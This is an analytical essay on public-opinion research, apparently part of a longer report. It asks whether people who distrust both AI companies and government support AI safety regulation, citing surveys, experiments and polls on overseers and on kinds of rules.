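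Pitlik and Kouba found, contrary to Aghion and colleagues, that distrustful people do not always want more government, which matters for AI. Among people who distrusted strangers, those with more confidence in companies than in the state wanted less intervention than those with more confidence in the state. In *Radical Distrust*, Pitlik and Rode (2019) found that people in 68 democracies who trusted strangers held more moderate views on government intervention. If distrust goes with stronger views both for and against intervention, an average will miss much of its effect.

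### Why distrust of companies matters more

In *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government ...*, Czeglédi (2022) repeated the analysis 289 times, separately for 113 countries at various dates. Again, people with more confidence in companies wanted less regulation on average, while confidence in government made almost no difference.

Czeglédi attributes this demand for regulation to the nirvana fallacy, which is comparing a flawed market with an imaginary perfect government. On this account, people judge companies by their motives, overlook how competition restrains them, and never count government failures as a drawback of regulation. He contrasts this with the view that people weigh the faults of markets against those of government, in which case trust in each should affect support for regulation about equally.

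The average, however, combines opposing results. Confidence in government had a statistically significant relationship with demand for regulation in 123 of the 289 analyses. People with more confidence in government wanted more regulation in 57 of these and less in the other 66. That is too many significant results to attribute to chance, and they would be unexpected if people simply ignored the quality of government. Distrust of government seems to mean different things in different places. In some countries, people who distrust government may want less of it, while in others they may be angry that it has left business alone.

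The economists Rafael Di Tella and Robert MacCulloch offer another explanation, which allows for cynicism. They suggest that when people see corruption, they blame the businesspeople who profit from it and want regulation partly as a punishment. People who think AI companies have bought the government might demand rules for the same reason. They would tell a pollster that they distrust both, but their demand for rules would be aimed at the companies.

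Czeglédi also found that confidence in companies mattered more in individualist countries, where people think individuals should look after themselves and their immediate families. The United States scores 91 out of 100 on the individualism measure he used, and Germany scores 67. If his result holds for AI, falling trust in AI companies should raise demand for regulation more in the United States than in most countries. But the effects are modest. His full set of variables, including income, education and age, explained on average only about 8% of the differences between people in the same country.

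### When distrust of government reduces support

Hetherington developed his theory to explain why American policy became more conservative after the 1960s although the public did not. In *Why Trust Matters*, he argued that people had lost faith in the federal government, which has to deliver most progressive policies. As trust fell, so did support for welfare, food stamps and programs aimed at racial minorities. He thought many Americans still shared the goals of these programs but no longer believed that the government would achieve them.

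In this theory, political scientists describe trust in government as a rule of thumb that saves people from studying each policy. Trust should most influence people who will pay for a program without benefiting from it. Someone who receives food stamps can see what they do, but a taxpayer who will never need them has to trust the government to spend the money well.

Rudolph and Evans (2005), in *Political Trust, Ideology, and Public Support for Government Spending*, extended the idea from money to principles. A conservative who supports higher government spending compromises a principle that a liberal doesn't, and so should need more trust in government. They found that trust had a significantly larger effect on support for spending among conservatives than among liberals. In a later study, *Political trust, ideology, and public support for tax cuts*, Rudolph found the opposite pattern, with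 trust increasing support only among liberals.

Trust can therefore help a government of either party to win over its opponents. In an interview with Sides (2015), Hetherington and Rudolph gave the Iraq war as an example. Liberals who trusted the government during George W. Bush's presidency were much more likely than other liberals to support the war. Conservatives did not have to go against their inclinations to support it. Hetherington and Rudolph also blamed low trust for the shrinking of Barack Obama's economic stimulus in Congress. Supporting more spending in a recession required people to trust the government, but supporting tax cuts did not, so Republicans had the easier argument.

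Studies of other costly policies mostly agree. Macdonald's *Trust in government and American public opinion toward foreign aid* found that Americans who trusted their government were more supportive of spending on foreign aid, which taxpayers fund and foreigners receive. Tuxhorn and D'Attoma's *Trust in institutions* found that liberals and conservatives who trusted institutions made similar choices about tax increases and spending cuts when asked to balance the federal budget in a simulation. Stefan Svallfors, whose work Pitlik and Kouba discuss, found in 29 European countries that people who saw their government as efficient and fair were more favorable to higher taxes and spending. Belief in equality was also more strongly linked to support for higher taxes and spending among people who thought that government worked well.

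Environmental policy is a closer parallel to AI policy, because both require people to make sacrifices now to prevent harm later. Using a 2016 survey of 23 European countries, Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin (2019) found that belief in climate change was more strongly associated with support for fossil fuel taxes among people who trusted politicians. People who accept that a problem is serious can still be unwilling to pay a government they distrust to fix it.

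### Does trust cause the support?

Nearly all of this evidence compares trusting people with distrustful people at one point in time, and the two groups differ in many other ways. In *Political Trust and Redistribution Preferences*, Devine tried to change people's trust and see whether their policy views changed too. In four experiments with nearly 7,000 people in the United Kingdom between 2020 and 2022, some participants read an account by an anonymous scientist who had worked with the government and found it competent and honest. Others read a version in which the scientist found it incompetent and dishonest, and a comparison group read about working in a bookshop.

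The stories changed people's trust in the government by about a third of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They had no detectable effect on how much people wanted to spend on pensions, the health service or unemployment benefits, and any effect was at most a tenth of the difference between the two parties' voters. In two of the experiments, Devine told half the participants that more spending would mean higher taxes. Trust should matter most in that case under Hetherington's theory, but it made no significant difference there either.

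Reading a 150-word story is different from living through years of disappointment with a government, so Devine also followed about 12,600 Swiss people for up to 19 years. Those who trusted the government more tended to favor higher social spending, though only slightly. But when a person's own trust rose or fell, their views on spending did not change, even several years later. This suggests that some lasting feature of people, such as temperament or social position, explains both their trust and their views on spending.

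The one partial exception came from some of the Swiss analyses, where support for redistribution rose with trust among right-wing people, much as Rudolph and Evans would expect, but fell among left-wing people. Devine treats this result cautiously because other tests of the theory failed.

Given these studies, we can't safely assume that support for government policies would rise or fall with trust in government. They don't refute the whole theory, though, because they are about welfare and pensions in two European countries, and many of the participants stood to benefit from the spending.

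### Can both theories be right?

The two theories largely concern different policies and different kinds of distrust. Aghion and colleagues ask what people want done about businesses that might harm them, while Hetherington asks what people will give up so that government can act. A simple combination of the two is that distrust of companies raises demand for restraints on them, while distrust of government lowers support for policies that require sacrifices from citizens.

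The part of this account about companies has better support. Pitlik and Kouba's results suggest this, as do Czeglédi's averages. Harring (2018) linked distrust of commercial actors to support for punitive environmental measures in a Swedish survey. But most of the evidence is correlational, and dislike of capitalism could produce both the distrust and the demand for rules.

The half of the explanation about government describes a pattern in opinion reasonably well but may not describe a cause. Devine's experiments are evidence against a causal link, at least for welfare. The Iraq war also fits awkwardly, because supporting it required liberals to sacrifice principle more than money. If sacrifices of principle count, a conservative who dislikes regulation may need to trust the government before supporting even a rule whose costs fall entirely on companies.

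The combined account would be wrong if people who distrust the government were much less willing than others to restrain companies, even when the rule cost citizens nothing and both groups had the same views of companies and of regulation in general. It would also be wrong if trust in government mattered no more for support for a fuel tax than for support for a ban on selling inefficient appliances. The best test would randomly vary people's trust in companies and, separately, their trust in government, then ask about several policies with different costs. Devine varied only trust in government and asked only about spending.

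### Which kind of policy are AI safety measures?

Required testing, independent review and disclosure mainly restrain companies. Most people would never notice the burden, and could reasonably support such rules without trusting the government with anything of their own. If the combined account is right, distrust of AI companies should raise support for these measures, and distrust of government should do little to reduce it.

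Letting government block releases requires somewhat more trust than having safety tests published, because an official has to judge which systems are dangerous and could abuse that power or take bribes. In Verasight's June poll, support for a power to block releases was eight points lower than support for publishing safety tests. This is consistent with distrust lowering support, but the gap is small and may have other causes.

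Slowdowns and bans restrain companies, but they could also deprive the public of better medicines, useful products or jobs. Most people in Quinnipiac's poll still supported independent safety standards that would slow development, which suggests that they either accept these losses or do not yet feel them to be real. That support would be easier to lose if opponents could name a treatment that a rule had delayed. A tax to fund a large AI agency would resemble the programs that Hetherington studied even more closely.

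Ideology complicates these predictions. IGC (2026), the Florida State University institute that published the survey by Goldberg and colleagues, reports that liberals who were more pessimistic about political leaders were also more critical of capitalism, while more pessimistic conservatives were more concerned about government overreach. The same pessimism could therefore lead a liberal to see an AI safety law as a restraint on companies and a conservative to see it as more power for the government.

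How politicians describe the regulator may also matter. Hetherington and Rudolph found that Americans trusted particular agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency, much more than "the government in Washington". They also found that telling people about the government's successes barely improved their trust in it. They advised anyone who wants government to solve a problem to talk about specific parts of government. Advocates of AI safety rules have no such part to name because there is no single federal AI agency.

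## Do people who distrust both want stronger AI safety measures?

In a 2023 American survey, people who distrusted both AI companies and governments were somewhat more willing than average to slow AI down. They also tended to distrust the technology itself, which accounts for almost all of the difference. In a larger survey of seven countries in late 2025, neither kind of trust was clearly connected to whether people thought AI needed regulation. In both surveys, the belief that AI is dangerous predicted these views better than trust in companies or governments did.

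Few researchers have studied public opinion on governing AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of attitudes toward AI, and only 17 dealt with its ethics and governance. Even fewer measured both trust and policy views in the same people, which is necessary to answer this question.

### An American survey on slowing and banning AI

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analyzed an online survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for two kinds of policy on scales from 1 to 7. The scale for slowing AI averaged two questions about government regulation that slows development and one about public campaigns to slow it. The scale for bans averaged views on banning AI that is smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and the development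 of sentient machines. Average support was 4.8 for slowing AI and 4.7 for bans, slightly above the neutral point of 4.

The measure of trust in companies also combined three questions: how much people trusted the companies, whether the creators of language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators can control it. The question about profits comes close to measuring cynicism. The average and spread of the answers to it imply that about half of respondents said no, a little over a fifth said yes, and the rest were unsure.

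The study measured trust in government with one question about how much people trusted governments as part of the AI system and two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. It measured trust in AI technologies, such as chatbots and robots, separately.

Bullock and colleagues then estimated how each kind of trust was related to support among people with similar politics, education, trust in AI technologies and other characteristics. They reported the results in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers are spread. One standard deviation in support for slowing AI was about 1.6 points on the 7-point scale.

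People who distrusted companies more were more supportive of slowing AI and of bans, as theories of regulation would suggest, but people who distrusted government more were less supportive of both. One standard deviation more trust in companies went with 0.27 standard deviations less support for slowing AI and 0.11 less for bans, while one standard deviation more trust in government went with 0.23 more support for slowing AI and 0.20 more for bans.

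### What happens when someone distrusts both

Someone whose trust in both government and companies is one standard deviation below average, but who is otherwise average, is predicted to support slowing AI about as much as the average person. Low trust in government lowers this person's predicted support by 0.23, and low trust in companies raises it by 0.27. The net effect of +0.04 is less than a tenth of a point on the 7-point scale and too small to distinguish from zero. For bans, low trust in government lowers predicted support by 0.20 and low trust in companies raises it by 0.11, which leaves this person slightly less supportive than average (−0.09).

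Bullock and colleagues also compared people who saw AI as equally risky. In this comparison, the coefficient for trust in government fell to 0.16 for slowing AI and 0.12 for bans. The coefficient for trust in companies shrank to −0.14 for slowing AI and became +0.05 for bans, a result that could be due to chance. Someone low on both kinds of trust would score −0.16 + 0.14 = −0.02 on slowing AI and −0.12 − 0.05 = −0.17 on bans.

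The unadjusted correlations give a different impression. A correlation of 0 means that two answers are unrelated, and one of 1 or −1 means that each perfectly predicts the other. Trust in companies had a correlation of −0.41 with support for slowing AI, so people who distrusted companies were clearly more in favor of slowing it. For trust in government, the correlation was only −0.05. The two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.50 with each other.

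These three figures are enough to predict the views of someone one standard deviation below average on both kinds of trust, without assuming that the person is average in any other way. Such a person's predicted support for slowing AI is (0.05 + 0.41) / (1 + 0.50) = 0.31 standard deviations above average, where the denominator accounts for the overlap between the two kinds of trust. This is a noticeable difference of about half a point on the 7-point scale. The same calculation for bans gives 0.18.

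| People compared | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with no adjustments | +0.31 | +0.18 |
| People alike in background and trust in AI technologies | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| People also alike in how risky they think AI is | −0.02 | −0.17 |

*Predicted support of someone one standard deviation below average in trust in both government and companies, relative to an average person, in standard deviations.*

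Trust in AI technologies explains most of the gap between the first two rows. People who distrust both institutions usually distrust chatbots and robots too, and people who distrust the technology are much more willing to restrain it. The second row excludes this effect by comparing people who trust AI equally. Its result therefore applies to a rather unusual person, who distrusts the companies and the government but has average trust in the companies' products.

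The adjustment also explains why trust in government had almost no raw correlation with support but a clear positive relationship in the full analysis. People who trust government also tend to trust companies and AI, and those kinds of trust go with less support for slowing AI. In the raw figures, this nearly cancels out the positive relationship between trust in government and support. Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance*, found a similar overlap across countries. People who thought AI benefited society had more trust in a wide range of actors that might govern it, including rival powers.

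The choice between the rows depends on whether distrust of companies leads to distrust of AI or the reverse. If people distrust chatbots because they distrust the companies that build them, distrust of companies raises support for restraints partly by making people distrust AI. The adjustment wrongly removes that part of the effect, so the first row would be closer to the truth. But if people dislike AI first and then come to dislike everyone involved with it, the adjustment is right, and distrust of the institutions adds little. A survey taken at one time can't settle this, and both explanations are probably true of some people.

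The first row does show something that matters to politicians: people who distrust both sides favor restraints, on average. Even the lowest figure in the table, −0.17, would put support for bans at about 4.4 out of 7, above the neutral point.

People who distrust both are also common. If the correlation of 0.50 held among the Americans Pew Research Center surveyed in 2026, and if both kinds of trust follow a bell curve, about 47% of adults distrusted both AI companies and the government as a regulator of AI. That fits the earlier estimate of somewhat more than 40%.

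### Trust in government or belief in its power?

Two of the three questions in the government measure are about power rather than trustworthiness. A cynic who thinks the government could easily regulate AI but will protect the companies instead would give trusting answers to both. Conversely, people who think no government can control AI have a reason not to ask for regulation, even if they think officials are honest.

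Bullock and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated their analysis using only the question about trust. The relationship between trust in government and support for slowing AI fell from 0.23 to 0.09, and the relationship with support for bans fell from 0.20 to 0.09. Both remained statistically significant, but barely. Some of the drop may be an artifact, because single questions are less reliable than averages of several, which usually makes relationships look weaker. Still, much of the original relationship probably reflects the belief that regulation can work.

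This measure also changes the worked example. Someone low on both kinds of trust would be 0.12 more supportive of slowing AI than an average person with the same background and trust in AI, and about as supportive of bans (−0.02). Without adjustments, the figures would be 0.41 and 0.27. Distrust of government seems to reduce support for restraining AI much less than a feeling that government is powerless does. That would make sense if people want the government to act against companies even if they distrust it, but see no point in asking for something they think it cannot do.

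### Seven countries and a broader question

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how strongly people agreed that AI "requires regulation", on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average answer was 5.3. They also asked how much confidence people had in their national government and in technology companies.

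Neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies was significantly related to support for regulation in the main analysis, which adjusted for country, background, ideology, knowledge of AI and perceived risk. People with high trust in government scored 0.12 points higher on support for regulation than people with low trust, and the same comparison for trust in technology companies gave a difference of 0.13 points. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than people who saw it as an opportunity.

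Together, the two trust estimates imply that someone with low trust in both would score about a quarter of a point lower on support for regulation than someone with high trust in both. Lundgren and Tallberg don't report whether this difference is statistically significant. Two differences that could each be due to chance can be significant when added together, so their results don't prove that people who distrust both hold the same views as everyone else. If their views do differ, people who distrust both support regulation slightly less.

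A second analysis measured only whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, not how strongly. People with high trust in technology companies were significantly more likely to agree than people with low trust. Their odds were about 30% higher, which would raise a 70% chance of agreeing to 75%. Trust in government again made no significant difference.

This is the opposite of what Bullock and colleagues found for slowing AI, but the two results may be compatible. Someone who trusts technology companies can easily agree that AI requires regulation, since many of the companies say so and the rules might be mild. The same person has less reason to support slowing the companies down. Some people may also give positive answers to most survey questions, which would make trust and agreement appear to go together. The American survey was less prone to this problem because one of its questions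 asked about opposing regulation. In any case, a result that appears in only one of two analyses is weak evidence.

### Choosing between kinds of regulation

Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms wrote them, and whether they applied nationally or internationally.

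Respondents chose safety proposals 12.5 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. They also preferred rules developed by governments to those developed by firms, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each. The preference for safety was similar for AI in policing, war and the workplace, while the preference for government rules appeared only in policing and war.

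| Country | Agreement that AI requires regulation (1–7) | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 5.3 | +9 | −3 | +5 |
| China | 5.6 | +1* | +10 | −4 |
| Germany | 5.3 | +21 | +6 | +4 |
| India | 4.8 | +3* | +2* | +5 |
| South Africa | 5.1 | +14 | −3* | +7 |
| United Kingdom | 5.5 | +22 | +5 | +3 |
| United States | 5.4 | +17 | +3 | 0* |

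*The last three columns show differences in percentage points in how often people chose a proposal. An asterisk marks a difference that could be chance.*

Americans preferred regulation aimed at safety by 17 points, but regulation written by government by only 3. The least popular combination across all countries was national regulation developed by technology firms to promote innovation, which Lundgren and Tallberg compare to the current American approach. Every option in the experiment was a form of regulation, so the results can't show how many people would have preferred none.

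Trust was more closely related to who people thought should write the rules. People who trusted their government more preferred government rules more strongly, and people who trusted technology companies more preferred them less strongly, though even people who trusted the companies slightly preferred government rules. These comparisons were exploratory and looked at one kind of trust at a time, so they don't show what people who distrust both would choose. Their low trust in government should weaken their preference for government rules, while their low trust in companies should strengthen it.

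### Why perceived risk matters more

In the American survey, Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk by asking respondents whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and whether it might harm them, other Americans and future generations. Among people with the same levels of trust, those who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations more supportive of slowing AI and 0.59 more supportive of bans. Background and trust together explained 28% of the differences in support for slowing AI and 20% for bans. Adding perceived risk raised both figures to 46%.

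The seven-country results show a similar pattern, but the relationship was much weaker. People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to want regulation, and in the conjoint experiment they had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. But people who considered AI neither a risk nor an opportunity were the least likely to want regulation, scoring 0.21 points lower than those who saw it as an opportunity. This may be because people with no view of AI's effects don't see what there is to regulate, while optimists still want rules for something important.

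The questions themselves account for some of the strength of the American result. Someone who says AI may cause human extinction has almost committed themselves to supporting a ban on smarter-than-human AI. When both answers come from the same questionnaire, a general unease about AI can also raise them together. Bullock and colleagues checked for this problem and thought it was unlikely to be severe, but their checks can't rule it out.

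In both surveys, people who distrusted companies or government also tended to think AI was riskier. In the American data, someone one standard deviation below average on both kinds of trust would be expected to score about a third of a standard deviation higher on perceived risk than someone with average trust. Most people can't test an AI system, so they have good reason to judge its safety partly by who makes it and who checks it. Distrust may therefore raise support for restraints by making AI seem more dangerous. If so, the analyses that hold perceived risk constant understate the effect of distrust on that support.

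Perceived risk also helps explain why distrust of institutions alone is a poor guide to what someone wants. On this point, the surveys fit the economic model by Aghion and colleagues, in which demand for regulation depends on both how much harm people expect and whom they distrust.

### When nearly everyone wants some regulation

German evidence shows how much the results depend on the question. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, about 90% of whom said there should be legal requirements for AI. They used a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help predict others.

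People's views of the European Union's planned AI rules were the best predictor of their support for legal requirements, accounting for about a third of the variation. Among those who thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, 93% wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who thought the rules were too strict. The next best predictors were voting intention and recent exposure to news about AI. Support was 94% among left-wing voters, 88% among right-wing voters and 84% in a mixed group that included nonvoters. The analysis included no measure of trust in companies or government, so it can't test the effect of distrust directly.

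Perceived risk, the best predictor in the American survey, explained almost none of the variation in support for legal requirements in Germany, where 90% of people supported them and there was little disagreement to explain. But perceived risk was strongly related to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Among those who strongly agreed that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.

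Stricter policies divide people more. In September 2023, Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, asked about "much stricter" oversight of commercial AI research. Support was 62% in Germany and 64% in Spain, and about a quarter of people in each country were neutral. People who generally avoided risks were more supportive in both countries. Vesely and Kim didn't measure trust either, but support was lower than the 90% who wanted some legal requirements, which suggests that a study of trust should ask about demanding policies.

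A separate German study from 2023, by König, Wurster and Siewert, did measure trust in political institutions and distinguished between hard and soft regulation. *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain* (Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the German study found people with low trust in government and parliament were more likely to support voluntary rules or none. This agrees with the American finding that people who distrust government tend to be less supportive of tough measures.

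Miranda Olivares and colleagues examined opinion in Spain, where the EU makes many of the rules for AI. They concluded that support for regulation depended heavily on how people viewed the different levels of government involved, and that the main ideological predictor was whether people preferred free markets or state intervention. Spaniards who distrust their national government may still support regulation because they expect the EU to provide it. Americans have no government above the national level to turn to, although they may look to their states.

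### Why the American and international results differ

The American survey found clear relationships between trust and support, but the seven-country survey found almost none. Much of this difference probably comes from the different policies they asked about. Slowing or banning AI would impose obvious costs on companies, while the statement that AI "requires regulation" is compatible with nearly any rule.

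The trust questions also differed. Bullock and colleagues asked about trust in governments and companies in connection with AI, which should be more closely related to views on AI policy than general trust is. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about trust in national governments and technology companies in general, and a person's confidence in technology companies may depend more on their experience with products such as phones than on their views about AI.

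Pooling countries could also hide relationships. Chinese and American citizens who trust their governments are trusting very different institutions. If trust in government raises support for AI regulation in some countries and lowers it in others, as Czeglédi found for demand for regulation in general, the average effect may be close to zero even though trust matters in most places. Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for each country's average level of support, but their main analysis estimated a single relationship between trust and support for all seven countries.

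Some of their respondents weren't paying much attention, which would make real relationships harder to detect. Thirty-nine percent of all respondents, and 44% of the Americans, failed a test of whether they read a question carefully and followed its instructions. Excluding these people barely changed the conjoint results, but the researchers don't report the same check for the relationship between trust and support.

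The date of a survey may matter most in the United States, because Democrats, who favor AI regulation more than Republicans do, overtook them in distrust of the government on AI between the two surveys. As more supporters of regulation come to distrust the government, the positive correlation between trust and support for regulation should weaken, and might even reverse. The 2023 estimates would then not be a reliable guide to American opinion in later years.

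In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey of Americans, people's trust in the institutions managing AI did not predict whether they supported developing it, according to *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024). This result is only loosely related to the later ones, because people can support both AI development and safety rules.

### The missing test

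Bullock and colleagues measured trust in both government and companies, as did Lundgren and Tallberg, but neither team reports how the two interact. Both teams assume in their analyses that distrust of companies has the same effect on people whatever they think of the government. The worked example depends on this assumption because it adds the two effects.

Adding the separate effects of distrusting companies and distrusting the government could overestimate or underestimate support for regulation among people who distrust both. Distrust of companies might raise support mainly among people who trust the government, because the others expect regulators to be bought or incompetent. People who distrust both would then be less supportive than predicted, and might give up on policy altogether. But they may be more supportive than predicted if thinking neither side is honest makes them especially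 keen on strict limits that leave nothing to anyone's judgment.

Researchers could test this by adding an interaction term, which measures whether the effect of one kind of distrust depends on the other. The data from the 2023 American survey are public, so they could try this without new interviews. But interactions are hard to detect in a sample of 1,099, and a null result would be only weak evidence that there is no interaction. The seven-country survey has 13 times as many people, but only about 2,000 of them are American. Its question about regulation is also so broad that most people agree with it regardless of whom they trust.

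## What rules and overseers does a distrustful public prefer?

When pollsters ask who should regulate AI, Americans tend to choose independent experts. They also prefer legal requirements to voluntary measures by about three to one, and safety standards to bans by a similar margin. Few of these polls compare trusting and distrustful people, so they show what a largely distrustful public wants but not whether distrust is the reason. Most of the evidence on that question comes from Europe and from other policy fields.

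### Choosing an overseer

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organization RAND in March and April 2025. About 78% rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10. The researchers then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The choices were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight and "none of the above".

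"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of the people who chose one of the six options picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues suggest that people see shared control as more legitimate than control by one country or by companies alone. The result is still surprising, because 72% of the same respondents rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10. A public-private partnership would also combine two institutions that most Americans distrust. People may expect the partners to monitor each other, but the survey didn't ask for reasons, and some respondents may just have liked the word "partnership".

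People who cared more about monitoring were more likely to favor international control. Each extra point they gave monitoring on the 10-point scale raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" by about 23%, and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12%. It lowered the odds of choosing private firms by about 9% and made no clear difference for public-private partnerships. People who worried about Chinese leadership in AI tended to favor the US government and American firms instead.

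A cynic who trusts nobody would choose "none of the above," but Sargent and colleagues interpret that answer as having no opinion, which is plausible because the question had no "not sure" option. GovAI's *Additional data analysis results* linked this kind of answer to inattention in an older survey about AI. Some people may also have wanted an overseer that wasn't on the list, such as a panel of scientists.

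When a survey offers such a panel as an option, it is usually the most popular choice. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, asked people to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Entity | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
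| A new federal AI agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

International control got much less support here than in the RAND survey, perhaps because Navigator mentioned the United Nations, or because people who wanted a neutral body could choose experts instead. The questions also differed, since RAND asked who should run AI systems and Navigator asked who should regulate them. Someone could want a partnership to run them and experts to regulate them.

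Experts also rank first in other surveys. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that in early 2026, 71% of Americans trusted independent experts to guide AI, compared with 61% for tech companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) also found that independent scientists were the most trusted. Companies rank above federal agencies in Fathom's survey but below a proposed federal agency in Navigator's. People may think an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would do better than existing agencies.

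### Does distrust lead people to experts?

European surveys from before the euro crisis suggest that people who distrusted their parliament, government and parties were more favorable to having independent experts, instead of elected politicians, make political decisions (Bertsou and Pastorella, 2016, *Technocratic attitudes*). Support for experts was also higher among people who were less convinced of the merits of democracy, and among people in countries with a history of one-party rule.

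Bertsou and Pastorella also describe American research by John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse, who found that people would rather leave decisions to impartial experts or businesspeople than take part in politics. Studies in Finland and the Netherlands found similar attitudes, mainly among people with less education and less trust in politics. But the same studies found growing support for direct democracy, which gives experts no special role. Distrustful people may mostly want someone other than the current politicians to decide.

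If distrust has the same effect on opinions about AI, that would help explain why experts do so well in American polls. But the RAND results don't fit this explanation neatly. Compared with people in households earning less than $25,000, those in households earning $100,000 or more had about three times the odds of choosing a public-private partnership over "none of the above", and more than twice the odds of choosing a multinational one. Support for partnerships therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from people the present system has served badly.

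### Does distrust change the kind of rule?

Research on environmental policy suggests that distrustful people prefer regulation to rewards or taxes. Harring's cross-country study, *Reward or Punish?*, found that people with worse public institutions were more favorable to coercive regulation and less favorable to rewards for good behavior. He attributes this to people in badly governed countries trusting one another less. Aghion and colleagues also linked low trust to demand for regulation. *Cooperation or Punishment*, another study of environmental policy, proposes that among individuals, those with low trust similarly want more regulation but less taxation.

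Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) describes a survey of 6,000 people in Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden. Those who trusted politicians most were more likely to support most climate policies. Regulations such as efficiency standards for cars were relatively popular, bans drew more mixed support, and environmental taxes were generally the least popular. Distrust may make people prefer regulation to taxes while lowering their support for both.

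Limits written into a policy can also win over people who distrust those in charge. For *A need for control?*, Jeannet, Heidland and Ruhs ran a conjoint experiment on asylum policy in eight European countries. People with less trust in European political institutions were less supportive of unlimited or unconditional protection for refugees. Limits and conditions reduced their uncertainty about a policy's effects. An AI law that stated which systems need testing and what happens when one fails might reassure distrustful people in the same way, though asylum policy raises very different concerns.

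### Promises, standards and bans

On June 10 and 11, 2026, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, asked 1,007 likely American voters to choose between kinds of AI rules. It reported their answers in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The respondents came from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer to take surveys, so the stated margin of error of 4.2 points doesn't cover differences between volunteers and other voters. The institute says YouGov got similar results when it repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023.

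| Choice offered | Chose the first | Chose the second | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| Government-led or company-led safety standards | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

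*Answers of likely voters to the AI Policy Institute, June 2026.*

The preference for required review is consistent with distrust of company promises. But it was weaker among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%, even though young adults gave the most cynical answers about companies' motives in Verasight's poll that month. This suggests that cynicism about companies may not be the main reason people want binding rules.

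The 38-point lead for government-led standards is much larger than the 3-point preference for government rules over company rules among Americans in the seven-country conjoint experiment. The wording probably explains much of the difference. In the conjoint experiment, technology firms wrote the rules, while the AI Policy Institute's company-led option also had them judge whether they were meeting their own standards. Many people would let engineers draft a safety standard but not judge their own compliance with it.

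In the two questions about bans, support depended heavily on the alternative. The ban would have made it illegal to build systems more powerful than existing ones until research proved them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% of voters chose the ban, but only 21% chose it over mandatory standards. If the same people answered both questions, as the published questionnaire suggests, at least 42% of voters chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation. Bullock and colleagues didn't offer standards as an alternative when they asked about bans, so some of the support they measured may also have come from people who would have preferred something milder.

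Voters also seemed to want protection against one government failing to act. Half would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, 20% would let states set their own rules without that condition, and 16% would bar states from regulating it. Voters also supported putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law, by 64% to 17%. This small federal office tests AI models but exists only by executive action, so a future president could abolish it. A law would make it harder to close, which gives people who distrust whoever is in power good reason to support one.

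### Do safeguards reduce opposition to data centers?

The AI Policy Institute asked similar questions about data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI. Asked to choose between banning new data centers from their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative included safeguards, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data centers. When the choice was between data centers with safeguards and data centers without them, 73% chose safeguards and 6% chose none.

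If the same voters answered both questions about the ban, at least a third of those who first chose it did not choose it again. Support for the ban fell by almost the same amount in both parties, from 63% to 44% among Democrats and from 49% to 29% among Republicans, although Democrats were still evenly split between the ban and data centers with safeguards. A plurality of voters, 47%, supported regulated data centers, although AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) describes this as a majority.

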